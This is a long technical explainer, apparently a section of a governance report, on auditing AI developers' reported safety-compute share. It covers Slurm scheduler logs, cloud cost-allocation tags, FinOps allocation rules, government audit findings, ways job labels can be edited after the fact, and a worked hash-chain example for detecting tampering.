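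Spare capacity further weakens the incentive to submit jobs to the correct queue. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes Philly, a system Microsoft used to share GPUs between product groups. Each group had its own queue and a quota of GPUs, but the scheduler lent unused GPUs to any queue that needed more. It stopped jobs to reclaim GPUs only once 90 percent of all GPUs were in use, so a job in the wrong queue would delay nobody when many GPUs were idle.

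Lending also means that a team's usage can differ from its quota. Suppose a safety team has a quota of 1,000 GPUs on a cluster of 5,000 and uses 600 on average, while other teams borrow the remaining 400. The team's quota is 20 percent of the cluster, but it uses only 12 percent. A company that reported quotas as usage would overstate its safety compute by two-thirds, even if every job were labeled correctly.

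Queue times can also lead people to mislabel jobs. At the Shanghai laboratory, evaluation jobs were the smallest and shortest but waited longest, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining (the long first stage of training a model). Someone who belongs to two accounts has a reason to use the one with the shorter queue. If that is the safety account, the recorded safety share rises even if nobody meant to inflate it.

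Some companies let low-priority jobs run on idle chips for free. In Slurm, an administrator can do this with a quality-of-service class whose usage factor is zero, so its jobs add nothing to the account's running total. The log still records the GPUs and times for these jobs, but because the account isn't charged for them, its owner has little reason to check the records.

Catch-all project names are harder to sort out than wrong ones. If a third of the GPU-hours are recorded under "research" or "misc", an auditor has to examine those jobs one by one or leave them out of the safety total. Voluntary labels tend to cause the same problem. In *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey*, a support request to SchedMD, a cluster administrator said his site wanted to use workload keys to attribute usage to projects, but only for certain users and without enforcement. That was reasonable for sharing a cluster,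 but the keys would not give a project total for the whole cluster.

### What published logs contain

Several organisations have released logs from real AI clusters, mainly to help people design better schedulers. Most of the figures below come from a comparison in the Shanghai study, but the number of Philly jobs comes from Jeon and colleagues, who analysed 75 days of a longer log.

| | Philly (Microsoft) | Helios (SenseTime) | PAI (Alibaba) | Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
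|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Period covered | 75 days | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Jobs | 96,260 | 3.36 million | 1.26 million | 1.09 million |
| GPUs | 2,490 | 6,416 | 6,742 | 4,704 |
| Average GPUs per job | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

Alibaba's average is below one because its scheduler could assign a fraction of a GPU to a job. Only Acme was dedicated to language models.

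Jobs that finish normally use a surprisingly small part of the compute. The table gives the outcomes for the two clusters with comparable figures.

| Outcome | Philly, share of jobs | Philly, share of GPU time | Acme, share of jobs | Acme, share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 69% | 45% | About half | 20–30% |
| Cancelled by the user | 14% | 38% | About 7% | Over 60% |
| Failed | 17% | 18% | About 40% | About 10% |

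At Acme, users often cancelled large pretraining jobs to adjust the settings after something went wrong in training, or because the job froze without an error message. Most failed jobs failed early, so they used little compute.

Counting only completed jobs could greatly change the reported safety share. Suppose a company used 100 million GPU-hours, 5 million of them for safety. Its safety tests are short and mostly finish, so completed jobs account for 4 million of the safety hours but only 25 million of the other 95 million. The filtered report would give a safety share of 4 out of 29 million, or about 14 percent, when the real share is 5 percent.

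The number of jobs in a log depends on whether each restart is counted as a separate job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), which analyses the Helios logs, reports that counting each retry in the Philly log separately lowers the average job duration to 17,398 seconds, just under five hours. Total GPU-hours should be the same either way, as long as the log includes every attempt.

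Many of the GPU-hours in these logs involved little computing. On Philly, chips assigned to jobs were busy about 52 percent of the time on average. Jeon and colleagues call that an upper bound, because a chip counted as busy when any part of it was working. The Shanghai study found that the median GPU was 97 to 99 percent busy by a similar measure, but only about 40 percent by a finer one. In one evaluation job it followed, a test of programming skill, the model ran for only about half the time, and the rest was spent loading the model and data and checking the answers. A safety team that runs many short tests could therefore use a larger share of the GPU-hours than of the FLOP.

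Jeon and colleagues used scheduler records that contained each job's arrival time, the GPUs requested and assigned, and its final status. Each job's queue identified the product group. Alibaba's release, *cluster trace gpu v2020*, includes a table of group tags alongside its tables of jobs. Tags like these can help an auditor find jobs that belong together, but neither the tags nor the queues establish what the jobs were for.

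The Shanghai researchers wanted to know how much compute each stage of development used, but their log did not show this directly. They sorted the jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names, and left some unclassified. On the Kubernetes cluster, which ran about 20,000 GPU jobs, pretraining was 3.2 percent of jobs (roughly 640) and 94 percent of GPU time, while evaluation was 92.9 percent of jobs and 0.8 percent of GPU time. An auditor could read the scripts of all 640 pretraining jobs, whereas a random sample of jobs would be mostly small evaluation jobs.

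The study's categories did not include safety. "Evaluation" covered tests of accuracy as well as of fairness and harmful language, and all of these tests together used under 1 percent of that cluster's GPU time, so safety testing can't have used more than that. The study uses "alignment" to mean adapting a model to what users want, including by training it on examples for a particular purpose. At another company the same word might mean research on controlling dangerous systems, so an auditor who added up every job with "alignment" in its name would be counting different kinds of work at the two companies.

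The study counts about 684,000 GPU jobs, but the download page for *AcmeTrace*, the public version of this log, lists 470,497. The overall job counts differ by the same amount, about 213,000, so the gap is entirely in GPU jobs. The missing jobs may have been trivial, since the median job lasted two minutes, but someone reconciling the figures would still need to find out why they differ and how many GPU-hours the missing jobs used.

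### Shared model servers

The Shanghai logs contain no jobs that served models to users, because the laboratory did that on a separate cluster. When a company runs its model servers through the scheduler, one log entry can cover a lot of unrelated work. For example, if a company keeps a model running on 512 GPUs for 30 days, the log contains one job of 368,640 GPU-hours under the account "serving". During that month, the server might have answered customers' requests, produced training data for the next model and run the safety team's tests.

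To divide the hours, an auditor needs the server's own record of requests, which should show who sent each one and how many tokens (small chunks of text) the model read and wrote. If the safety team accounted for 10 percent of the tokens, the company could move 36,864 GPU-hours to safety. But writing a token usually takes more computing than reading one, so a simple count would assign too many hours to a team that sends long documents and gets short answers. The company should set the rule for dividing the hours before it sees the results.

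A server may also still be running at the end of the quarter. Slurm then shows its end time as "Unknown", and a report limited to finished jobs leaves out all 368,640 of its GPU-hours, making the total too low and the safety share too high.

### Jobs that AI agents start

Slurm's user field contains the login that submitted the job, so jobs that an AI agent submits under a researcher's login look like hers. She might ask the agent to test a new training method, and it might copy the last script it finds in her folder, changing the program but leaving "safety-evals" as the workload key. The log would then count a capability experiment as safety work. If the job runs overnight and uses only her own team's quota, it won't draw the usual complaint from another team.

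Giving each agent its own login would separate its jobs from those of its user. The company would also need to record which person or job started the agent, as Dean and Larsen propose. Slurm's comment field could hold this record, but Slurm saves comments only if an administrator turns that on, and the administrator can change them later. A separate login would show which agent launched a job, but it would not make it harder for the agent to put the wrong project name on that job.

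### Chips outside the scheduler

A scheduler records only the jobs that pass through it. Its logs miss work on servers that engineers may take out of Slurm to test hardware, and on machines that a team may rent from a cloud provider and log in to directly. The Shanghai study covers two clusters and leaves out others that the laboratory had for work such as autonomous driving. That made sense for a study of language models, but leaving out clusters would distort an estimate of the share of all the company's compute that goes to safety.

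Idle chips don't appear as jobs either, so the log's total is usually smaller than what the company holds. For example, a company with 10,000 GPUs could provide 21.6 million GPU-hours over a 90-day quarter. If the jobs in its log add up to 15 million, the other 6.6 million could be idle time, work outside the scheduler or lost records. If 1.5 million of the logged hours were for safety, that would be 10 percent of the logged compute but about 7 percent of what the company held. If another 1 million hours of safety work ran on machines outside the scheduler, the true share of what it held would be nearly 12 percent. An auditor can't tell from the job log alone which of these figures is right.

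## Cloud bills and cost-allocation tags

A cloud bill can help an auditor compare the jobs in a scheduler log with the chips a company holds, because the provider charges for every server the company rents, even if no job ran on it. Dividing the bill by purpose is harder, because it depends on cost-allocation tags, which the company writes itself, and on how the provider carries those tags from a server to a line on the bill.

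### How a tag gets onto the bill

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), an engineer can tag a server with a key and a value, such as "team" and "safety". Each resource can have only one value per key, so a server can't be tagged both "team: safety" and "team: product", although it can have a second key such as "project".

The tag appears in the billing reports only after someone turns on one of AWS's cost-reporting services, as AWS's *Using user-defined cost allocation tags* explains, and then activates the key in the billing console. According to AWS's *Activating user-defined cost allocation tags*, a new key can take up to 24 hours to appear in the console and up to 24 more to activate. Activating a key includes all its values, so a company can't activate "team: safety" without "team: product". An auditor should ask for the activation date, since a company may have tagged its servers long before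 it activated the key.

AWS then produces a file of the month's usage and costs with a column for each active tag. The file also includes untagged resources, and at the end of the month its total matches the bill. A company therefore can't remove a charge from the file by leaving off a tag, because the charge still appears with an empty tag column. An auditor can add up the lines and compare the sum with an invoice obtained directly from AWS.

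AWS also writes some tags itself, including "createdBy", which tracks who created each resource. This tag is better evidence than one the company typed, but it may not help much if one engineer launches servers for every team. In a company with many AWS accounts, only the central management account can activate tags, so an auditor can ask one small group of people which of them activated or deactivated each key.

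Google Cloud groups resources into "projects", which are administrative containers and may not match research projects. A company can export its billing data to a Google database. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export*, each row covers usage within one hour and identifies the project by its ID, name and labels (Google's word for its name-and-value pairs). This makes it easy to split a long run between two quarters, since charges before and after midnight on 31 March are in different rows.

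The more detailed version of the export adds the resource behind each cost, such as one virtual machine (a rented server that exists as software on the provider's hardware). Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* lists rented servers and the Kubernetes service among the products this covers. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on the export when they open the billing account to get more complete data. A company that waited a year may have invoices for that year but much less detail on what it used.

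In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, some kinds of resource don't pass their tags to the usage records, so a server can have a tag while its charges have none. Microsoft suggests filling this gap with a setting called tag inheritance. *Group and allocate costs using tag inheritance* describes how the setting copies tags to usage records from the billing account, a subscription (a container for a set of resources) or a smaller resource group.

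Tag inheritance increases the number of tagged billing records without anyone deciding what each server is for. If a subscription has the tag "purpose: safety" and a product team starts a server inside it, that server's charges inherit the safety tag. An auditor who sees 100 percent of Azure charges tagged should ask how many of the tags were inherited.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
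| Name for the pair | Tag | Label | Tag |
| What the company must turn on | The tag key | The billing export | Tag inheritance, to fill gaps |
| Main risk for an auditor | Key activated late | Export started late | Tags copied from a group |

### A bill with tagged, untagged and shared lines

The next table shows one month's bill for a hypothetical company that rents GPU servers at $2 per GPU-hour and uses the tag key "team".

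| Line on the bill | Tag "team" | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | safety | 500,000 | $1.0 million |
| GPU servers | pretraining | 3,000,000 | $6.0 million |
| GPU servers | product | 1,500,000 | $3.0 million |
| GPU servers | none | 1,000,000 | $2.0 million |
| Data storage for all teams | none | | $0.9 million |
| Network for all teams | none | | $0.4 million |
| Technical support | none | | $0.2 million |
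| **Total** | | **6,000,000** | **$13.5 million** |

Some team used the untagged GPU servers, but the company did not record which one. The last three lines are costs shared by all the teams, so no single tag would be right for them.

The untagged servers matter most when estimating the safety team's share of compute. The team has 10 percent of the tagged GPU-hours, but its share of all 6 million could be from 8 percent, if it used none of the untagged servers, to 25 percent, if it used all of them. Better tagging or the scheduler log would narrow that range. Shared costs such as storage and support only affect a share measured in dollars, since they have no GPU-hours.

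### How FinOps divides the rest

FinOps, the practice of tracking cloud spending and assigning it to the teams that cause it, developed around bills like this one. Its trade body, the FinOps Foundation, is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The foundation's guidance on assigning costs, *Allocation*, calls for a company to have three written strategies: which groups will receive costs, how tags and account names will identify those groups, and how to handle shared costs.

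Tagging rules usually consist of a list of required keys and permitted values, and software that applies or checks them when an engineer starts a server. Azure customers, for example, can write policies that ensure resources have the required tags. The Foundation also suggests warning teams when they start a resource with missing tags and tracking how often this happens. Such rules are good at finding missing tags, but they can't detect that a server tagged "safety" is training a product.

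Companies then either show each team its costs (showback) or deduct them from the team's budget (chargeback). Chargeback gives managers a reason to dispute charges for servers that belong to someone else, much as a GPU quota does on a shared cluster. Neither reveals work that a team mislabels on its own servers.

Shared and untagged costs still need a rule for dividing them among teams. The Foundation describes even splits, fixed percentages, and splits in proportion to spending or some measure of use. The table below applies three of these to the $3.5 million in untagged costs on the mock bill. The fixed-percentage split assumes that management has set the safety team's share at 20 percent.

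| Rule | Safety's part of the $2.0 million in untagged servers | Safety's part of the $1.5 million in shared costs | Safety total | Share of the $13.5 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | $0.67 million | $0.50 million | $2.17 million | 16% |
| Fixed 20% | $0.40 million | $0.30 million | $1.70 million | 13% |
| In proportion to tagged spending (10%) | $0.20 million | $0.15 million | $1.35 million | 10% |

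The safety team used the same chips in every row. If the company split the untagged and shared costs into equal thirds, it would assign the safety team more of those costs than the team spent on its own servers, and could report a safety share of 16 percent.

The proportional rule adds no information, though it looks the most neutral. A team with 10 percent of the tagged spending is assigned 10 percent of the rest, so its share of the whole bill is still 10 percent. Applying the rule to the untagged million GPU-hours assumes that the safety team used a tenth of them, when the auditor is trying to find out how many it used.

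Dividing by measured use is better where a measurement exists. If the scheduler log shows that safety jobs used 50,000 of the million untagged GPU-hours, the company can assign those 50,000 to safety, which brings the safety total to 550,000 out of 6 million, or about 9 percent. The company could divide the storage cost by the amount of data each team keeps. Either way, the auditor has to test a second record as well as the bill.

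The Foundation's guidance includes a check for these divisions. In its example, a company divides $200,000 of shared cost among four departments in proportion to their shares of a $1.2 million cloud bill, so a finance department with $225,000 of the bill is assigned $37,500. The company then confirms that the four parts add up to $200,000. This check catches arithmetic mistakes and forgotten departments, but all three rules in the table above would pass it.

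The Foundation also defines an Allocation Accuracy Index, which is the cost a company attributes directly to teams divided by its total infrastructure cost. On the mock bill it would be $10 million out of $13.5 million, or 74 percent. An auditor can use the index to see how much of a safety figure rests on a rule for dividing costs. Despite its name, the index doesn't test whether the direct attributions are right, so a mislabeled server raises the score as much as a correctly labeled one.

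According to the guidance, a company needs only enough detail to make good decisions. Several versions of its rules may be in force at once, and complete consistency may be hard to reach. Many companies starting out pay for shared items from a central budget without dividing them, which the guidance terms "informed ignore". At the most mature stage, software corrects or supplements the provider's tags after the bill arrives. This improves management reports, but the corrected tags are the company's own and no longer match the provider's file. An auditor should get both the provider's file and the corrected version, with a list of the differences.

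### A common format for several bills

A developer that rents from several providers gets a bill in a different format from each, which makes it easier to miss a cluster when adding up the total. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is meant to reduce that problem. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification* describes it as an open technical standard for cloud billing data, begun in 2023, that lets customers combine providers' bills without writing their own conversion rules.

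The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS spec v1.3* (2025) also covers contract commitments, which are customers' promises to buy a certain amount over a period. The Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025) describes fields in this version that show how recent and complete the data is. An auditor could use them to avoid calculating a quarter's share from a file that the provider was still updating.

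FOCUS makes the columns uniform, but each company still chooses its own tag values, so "safety" can mean different things in two developers' files.

### One line for a whole cluster

The mock bill has separate lines because the company gave each team its own servers. A large AI developer may instead rent an entire cluster for several years and put every team on it. The bill then has one large line, and a tag on that line applies to every job.

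For example, suppose the company rents 10,000 GPUs at a fixed charge of $14.4 million a month. For a 30-day month the bill shows 7.2 million GPU-hours with the tag "cluster: west". The scheduler log for the same month might contain these totals:

| Use in the scheduler log | GPU-hours | Part of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety accounts | 360,000 | 5% |
| Other research | 5,400,000 | 75% |
| Serving customers | 720,000 | 10% |
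| No job recorded | 720,000 | 10% |

A finance team can convert this to dollars by assigning 5 percent of the charge, or $720,000, to safety. If it also divides the cost of the unrecorded hours among the teams in proportion to use, the safety share rises to 5.6 percent.

Both dollar figures are calculated from GPU-hours in the scheduler log and a price. The bill provides outside evidence that the company paid for 7.2 million GPU-hours, but none about the 360,000. If a researcher ran a capability experiment under a safety account, the cost report would repeat the error and still match the log, so a match between the two does not confirm that the log is correct.

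Some cloud services do track individual jobs. When a customer runs a job on Vertex AI, Google's managed AI service, instead of renting servers and running its own scheduler, a billing label can identify the specific pipeline run, according to *FinOps for AI/ML*, a post on Google's developer forum. Google then has its own record of what the run cost, but the label doesn't establish that the run was safety work.

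A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud bill to divide, so it applies its own hourly rate to the scheduler log. FinOps teams increasingly do this work. The FinOps Foundation's guidance on the Allocation Accuracy Index suggests using internal cost data, accounting systems and equipment records. The company produces all of these itself, so an auditor needs an outside record, such as the chip supplier's invoices.

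### Splitting a server between containers

When several programs share a server under Kubernetes, the cloud provider's basic charge is for the server. A provider that also runs the Kubernetes service can see which pods were on the server and estimate what each one cost. FinOps practitioners call this split cost allocation.

The way a shared server's cost is split can greatly change the amount attributed to safety work. Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $16 an hour and runs two pods. A safety test has two GPUs and half the CPUs, and a training job has the rest. Splitting the cost by GPUs assigns the safety test $4 an hour, while splitting it by CPUs assigns $8.

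Before version 1.3 of FOCUS, a company's billing data could include the results of such a split without the method used to calculate them. The FinOps Foundation says the new columns let whoever generates the data show how it divided the cost. This helps auditors because the provider does the division and the auditor can repeat it.

With split costs, the bill comes closer to showing what each job cost, but the provider still gets the pod's name and project label from the company. The feature helps little when a developer rents bare servers and runs Slurm on them, because the provider has no list of the jobs.

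### What surveys find about tagging

The best-known evidence on how well companies assign their cloud costs comes from the FinOps Foundation's annual survey, which doesn't measure whether tags are correct. *State of FinOps* (2025) had 861 respondents, who together represented about $69 billion of public cloud spending. They ranked full allocation of cloud spending as their second priority, after reducing waste, which suggests that many had not achieved it. Fifty-seven percent planned to use FOCUS within a year, 24 percent were undecided and 18 percent had no plans to.

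The next edition, the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), had 1,192 respondents representing more than $83 billion in annual spending. Ninety-eight percent said their teams managed spending on AI, up from 63 percent a year earlier and 31 percent the year before that. Respondents said that assigning AI costs to business units was one of their main difficulties, and that it was harder than assigning ordinary computing costs. The new feature they most wanted was closer monitoring of AI spending, including GPU use. One respondent at a technology company said that speed to market came first, so "we are limiting guardrails not to slow down innovation and progress".

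That last comment is one person's opinion, but the pressure it describes is probably stronger at a company racing to train the next model. Other parts of the survey are harder to apply to AI developers. The respondents work in FinOps and chose to answer, so companies with no one in that job are likely to be missing. The FinOps Foundation keeps the survey open all year and doesn't pay respondents. Respondents also spend much less, averaging about $70 million a year on cloud services ($83 billion divided by 1,192). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026 alone, $5.56 billion, was about 80 times that yearly average. Most respondents also buy AI as one service among many, whereas GPUs make up most of an AI developer's bill.

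A CloudZero survey found that just over one in five businesses had assigned at least 75 percent of their cloud costs, up from 13 percent in its previous report. CloudZero sells software for tracking cloud costs and benefits when the problem looks large, so the result is a rough indication at best. A developer with a few big clusters might easily reach 75 percent by assigning each cluster to a department, without counting the safety work inside each one.

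### What government audits have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined 24 federal agencies for *Cloud Computing* (2026). Officials at 17 of them reported trouble managing and tracking the costs of cloud services. Interior Department officials, for instance, said that cost data differed from one provider to the next, which is the problem FOCUS tries to fix.

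Seven federal agencies took part in FinOps trials in 2023 and 2024. At the Office of Personnel Management, the trial helped establish a policy for tagging cloud costs and reporting them to management. The agency also saved more than $500,000 a year, but its officials credited changes to storage and purchasing commitments, so the savings aren't evidence that the tags were accurate. GAO based these findings on interviews and agency documents and did not compare the tags with what the servers had done.

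A different part of the GAO report is more useful for AI compute. Federal agencies record each contract in a central database under a single product code, based on what makes up most of the purchase. At thirteen agencies, some contracts coded as cloud included other services, or contracts coded as something else included cloud services. GAO concluded that the data was too imprecise to total federal cloud spending and left the amounts out of its report.

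The government had already replaced one cloud code with eight more detailed ones in October 2020, but this didn't solve the problem because each contract could still have only one. An AI developer with a single tag on a shared cluster has the same problem. Replacing "research" with eight more precise values would not help until the cluster's cost is divided between safety tests and capability experiments.

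GAO also found that many agencies did not follow a rule requiring them to verify their contract records every year and certify the result. For fiscal year 2023, 23 of 70 agencies did not complete the required report, and another 11 did not respond when GAO asked for theirs. If a law required AI developers to certify their own tags, a regulator would need to check that they had done so.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, TIGTA, found a more basic problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had trouble locating its cloud contracts. *TIGTA Faults IRS's Cloud Services Management*, an article in the New York accountants' publication The Trusted Professional, reports that the agency at first produced contracts for only 24 of 67 cloud applications on its inventory. After nearly three months of searching, it had found 65. TIGTA's *Management and Oversight of Cloud Managed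 Services Contracts* (2024) recommended a process for tracking these contracts, and guidance and training on how to code them.

The IRS audit was about contracts rather than tags on servers, and a developer that rents a few enormous clusters is unlikely to lose track of one of those contracts. Small rentals are easier to miss. A safety team that bought its own cloud account for an urgent experiment would get a separate bill, and the company could leave that account out of both the safety compute and the total without anyone noticing. An auditor can look for such accounts by searching the company's payments for the names of cloud providers and matching each payment to a bill.

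## How labels can be changed or misapplied after the fact

After a quarter ends, an administrator can still edit records of finished jobs in a company's scheduler log, and a finance team can regroup charges in its cloud bills. Many of these changes are routine, so an auditor needs a way to tell corrections from tampering.

Auditors call a difference between a reported figure and the correct one a misstatement, whether a mistake or a fraud caused it. Changing a job's label can correct a misstatement or create one, and Slurm handles both changes in the same way. Suppose a researcher forgets to name a project for a safety test, so Slurm records the job under her default workload key, "research". The next morning she asks an administrator to change the key to "safety-evals". A week before the company publishes its safety share, a manager asks for the same change to a run that tested a new training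 method.

An auditor can best tell honest corrections from misleading ones with evidence from before the edit. If Slurm stored the job script at submission, the auditor can compare the new label with it. The direction of the edits is weaker evidence. Even if nearly all of a quarter's edits move GPU-hours into safety, they may be honest, because at a company whose default key is "research", honest edits would mostly go that way too. Timing helps more, because people usually notice a wrong label within days. An auditor should start with large edits made months after the job or just before publication.

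### Editing a finished job

Administrators can use the sacctmgr command to change eight fields of a job in Slurm's accounting database, according to SchedMD's manual, *sacctmgr*. openSUSE's *sjobexitmod*, the manual page for a companion tool, shows that sacctmgr also works on completed jobs, with a one-line example that rewrites a job's outcome and comment.

| Field | What it contains | What an edit could do |
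|---|---|---|
| WCKey | The project name | Move the job into or out of safety |
| TRES | Resource counts, which can include GPUs | Change the job's GPU-hours |
| Comment, AdminComment, SystemComment, Extra, KV | Notes and other added data | Change the evidence of what the job was for |
| Derived Exit Code | A later judgement of whether the job succeeded | Change which jobs a report filters out as failed |

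Slurm does not allow a finished job's account to be edited, so the account is harder to alter than the workload key. A company that calculates its safety share from accounts therefore has a somewhat more secure but less precise record. Slurm does let an account's coordinator, usually its manager, reassign jobs between the accounts they control, though presumably only before the jobs finish.

Which fields can be edited also depends on the version of Slurm. Ubuntu's manual for Slurm 23.02.3 lists only six of the eight fields, omitting TRES and KV. A company that upgraded halfway through a four-year pledge may only then have gained the ability to edit resource counts, so an auditor should ask for the upgrade dates.

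Slurm keeps a list of transactions in its database, and the auditor can request all of them from the start of the period to the day of the report. To check that the list records edits to jobs, the auditor can ask an administrator to change the key on a harmless test job and then look for the entry. Someone with the database password could bypass sacctmgr and leave no transaction. The auditor can find such edits by comparing the current records with an earlier copy, such as a routine backup.

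Both tests depend on the old records being kept. Slurm keeps job and transaction records indefinitely by default, but the company can set a separate retention period for each. If it keeps job records for four years and transaction records for one, most edits to the older jobs will no longer be traceable. Slurm can also write records to an ordinary file and load them back later. Anyone able to edit that file in the meantime could change fields that sacctmgr doesn't let users edit, including the account.

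Honest repairs can also distort the compute total. When a job ends but the database doesn't record it, the job remains open there as a "runaway". Slurm can fix these jobs by setting each one's end time to the latest of its start, eligible and submit times and marking it completed. For a job that ran, the latest of those is normally the start time, so its recorded duration becomes zero.

Suppose a capability run used 1,000 GPUs for five days, or 120,000 GPU-hours, and then became a runaway job. If the company used 1 million GPU-hours in all, including 50,000 for safety, the routine fix would remove the run's hours from the total and raise the reported safety share from 5 percent to 5.7 percent without changing any label. An auditor can find these cases by listing completed jobs that held GPUs and whose recorded start and end times are the same, then checking the largest against the servers'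 own logs.

Slurm's individual job records are a better starting point for an audit than its running usage counters. Slurm can reduce these counters over time so that heavy users regain priority, and an administrator can reset an account's usage to zero.

### Tags and rules that reach into past months

A company that forgot to activate a cost-allocation tag on AWS can request a backfill, which applies the tag's current activation status to up to the previous twelve months. Backfill doesn't add a tag to a server that never had one.

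Backfill doesn't add a tag to charges from before the server was tagged, so an engineer can't use it to apply a false tag to earlier months. For example, an engineer tags a server "team: safety" in March, the company activates the key "team" in November, and in December it requests a backfill from January. The bills then show the tag on the server's charges from March onward, but not on those from January and February.

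Backfill changes the company's past cost files, so a file for April downloaded in May may have an empty tag column that is filled in a copy downloaded in December. The auditor can ask for AWS's history of backfill requests to check whether one explains the difference. If a charge's tag changed from one value to another, someone probably edited the file, because backfill wouldn't explain that change.

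AWS cost categories let a company group its charges using rules it writes, such as "put charges with the tag project: interpretability in the category Safety". The rules can group charges by account or service as well as by tag, and the company can apply a new rule to the previous twelve months. A server with no safety tag in March can therefore later appear under Safety in March's costs.

| Feature | How far back it reaches | Can it give old usage a category that its tags did not? |
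|---|---|---|
| AWS tag backfill | Up to 12 months | No |
| AWS cost categories | Up to 12 months | Yes |
| Google Cloud labels | Not before someone attached the label | No |
| Azure tag inheritance | The current month | Yes, from the subscription or resource group |
| The company's own grouping rules | Any period it has data for | Yes |

Providers revise these limits, so an auditor should confirm which ones applied during the period being audited. Google Cloud also exports billing data to a database that the customer controls, so the customer could edit the labels there even though Google doesn't apply labels retroactively.

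The last row matters most for a large developer, which will probably calculate its safety share with its own software. That software contains a list that assigns each project to a category. Suppose the company uses 100 million GPU-hours of research compute each quarter, with 4 million on projects in the safety category and 3 million on a project in another category that trains models to follow instructions more faithfully. If an employee moves that project to the safety category, the safety share rises from 4 percent to 7 percent, although no job record or tag changes.

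Applying a new labeling rule to earlier quarters can be the honest choice. If a company reports 4 percent for the first quarter under the old rule and 7 percent for the second under the new one, readers will think safety work grew by three-quarters. If the first quarter also comes to 7 percent under the new rule, restating it removes the false trend, provided the company explains why the figure changed.

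An auditor can check for changes to the list of labels that count as safety work by looking at its version history, which software teams usually keep. Applying the old and new lists to the same quarter's jobs shows how much of a change in reported safety compute came from the new list. A company that keeps its list in a spreadsheet without version history should save a dated copy with each report.

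### Renaming or moving a team

An administrator can move a Slurm account under a new parent account. If the company's report adds up whatever accounts are under "safety" on the day someone runs it, a reorganisation can change the reported totals for past periods.

Suppose the safety accounts used 4 million GPU-hours between April and June, and a team that adapts models for customers used 5 million. On 20 June the company moves that team into the safety division. A report that applies the new structure to the whole quarter shows 9 million GPU-hours of safety work. A report that counts the team as safety only from the date of the move adds just the last 11 of the quarter's 91 days, or about 0.6 million GPU-hours. If the team kept adapting models for customers after the move, both reports overstate safety compute.

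An auditor can find such moves by comparing Slurm's transactions with the staff directory or the announcement of the reorganisation. When an administrator deletes an account, Slurm removes it entirely only if it was created within the previous 24 hours and no job ran under it. Otherwise Slurm marks the account as deleted and shows it when a query includes the option for deleted entries. A renamed team may therefore appear as one deleted account and one new account, and the auditor should check that the report includes the jobs from both.

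### Keeping the original beside the correction

Slurm already keeps a job's original exit code when a user corrects it, much as accountants usually fix a mistake in a closed month by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. A program may finish its work and still return an error code, and SchedMD's *Job Exit Codes* describes how a user can then add a second code and a comment to the job's record.

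The workload key has no second field of this kind, so a new value replaces the old one. A company can keep a separate table of corrections that records the job number, the old and new labels, and who asked for each change, when, and why. A useful reason would point to something the auditor can check, such as the stored job script. The company could then publish the share of compute labeled as safety before and after corrections. If the two figures are 5.0 and 5.1 percent, the corrections hardly matter, but if they are 3 and 6 percent, the auditor would know to examine the corrected records.

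An administrator who can edit a job's record can probably also delete the table row that logged the change. Slurm can send the details of finished jobs to a second system, which the auditor could run. If each record is copied there as soon as the job ends, most of the edits described above would show up as differences between the two copies, even if the row were deleted.

AI developers may not want to give an outsider a continuous feed of their project names and the sizes of their training runs. A hash chain lets them give the auditor a single short number instead.

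### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record itself and on the previous record's hash.

The idea comes from work on dating documents. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking each time-stamp to earlier ones, so that even the company issuing the stamps could not backdate one. Later in the 1990s Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied related methods to computer logs, so that an attacker who took over a machine could not change earlier entries without detection.

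This example uses a toy hash function that can be worked out on paper. A capability label has the value 1 and a safety label has the value 2. Each record's hash is the remainder when (10 × previous hash + GPU-hours + label value) is divided by 97. For the first record, the previous hash is set to 0.

| Record | GPU-hours | Label | Sum | Hash (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
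| 1 | 640 | Safety | 0 + 640 + 2 = 642 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,200 | Capability | 600 + 1,200 + 1 = 1,801 | 55 |
| 3 | 300 | Safety | 550 + 300 + 2 = 852 | 76 |

At the end of the day the company sends the last hash, 76, to the auditor. It keeps the records to itself.

A month later someone changes the label on record 2 to safety, which raises the safety share of these three jobs from 44 percent to 100 percent. The sum for record 2 is now 1,802 and its hash should be 56, but the log still has 55, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. The editor can replace the 55 with 56, but then record 3 needs a new hash too, because its sum is now 560 + 300 + 2 = 862, which leaves 86. If the editor changes that as well, the log is consistent again, and nobody could find the edit from the log alone. The auditor can still tell that the log was changed, because it now ends in 86 and the auditor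 has 76 as the final hash.

Someone inside the company can recompute the whole hash chain and make any history look consistent. The chain therefore protects the records only because somebody outside the company holds the final hash.

Some edits leave the toy function's output unchanged. For example, an editor could change the label on record 2 to safety and lower its GPU-hours from 1,200 to 1,199, and the sum would still be 1,801. With real hash functions such as SHA-256, a widely used standard that produces numbers of 256 binary digits, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement record with the same hash.

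If the records no longer match the hash the company sent the auditor, something has changed since it was sent. The hash can't recover the original label, so the company still needs backups. The company can also edit records before it sends the hash, so a daily hash leaves up to a day for tampering and a quarterly one up to three months. For long jobs, the company should add one record at the start and another at the end. Otherwise it could wait until a three-month training run finished to choose the label.

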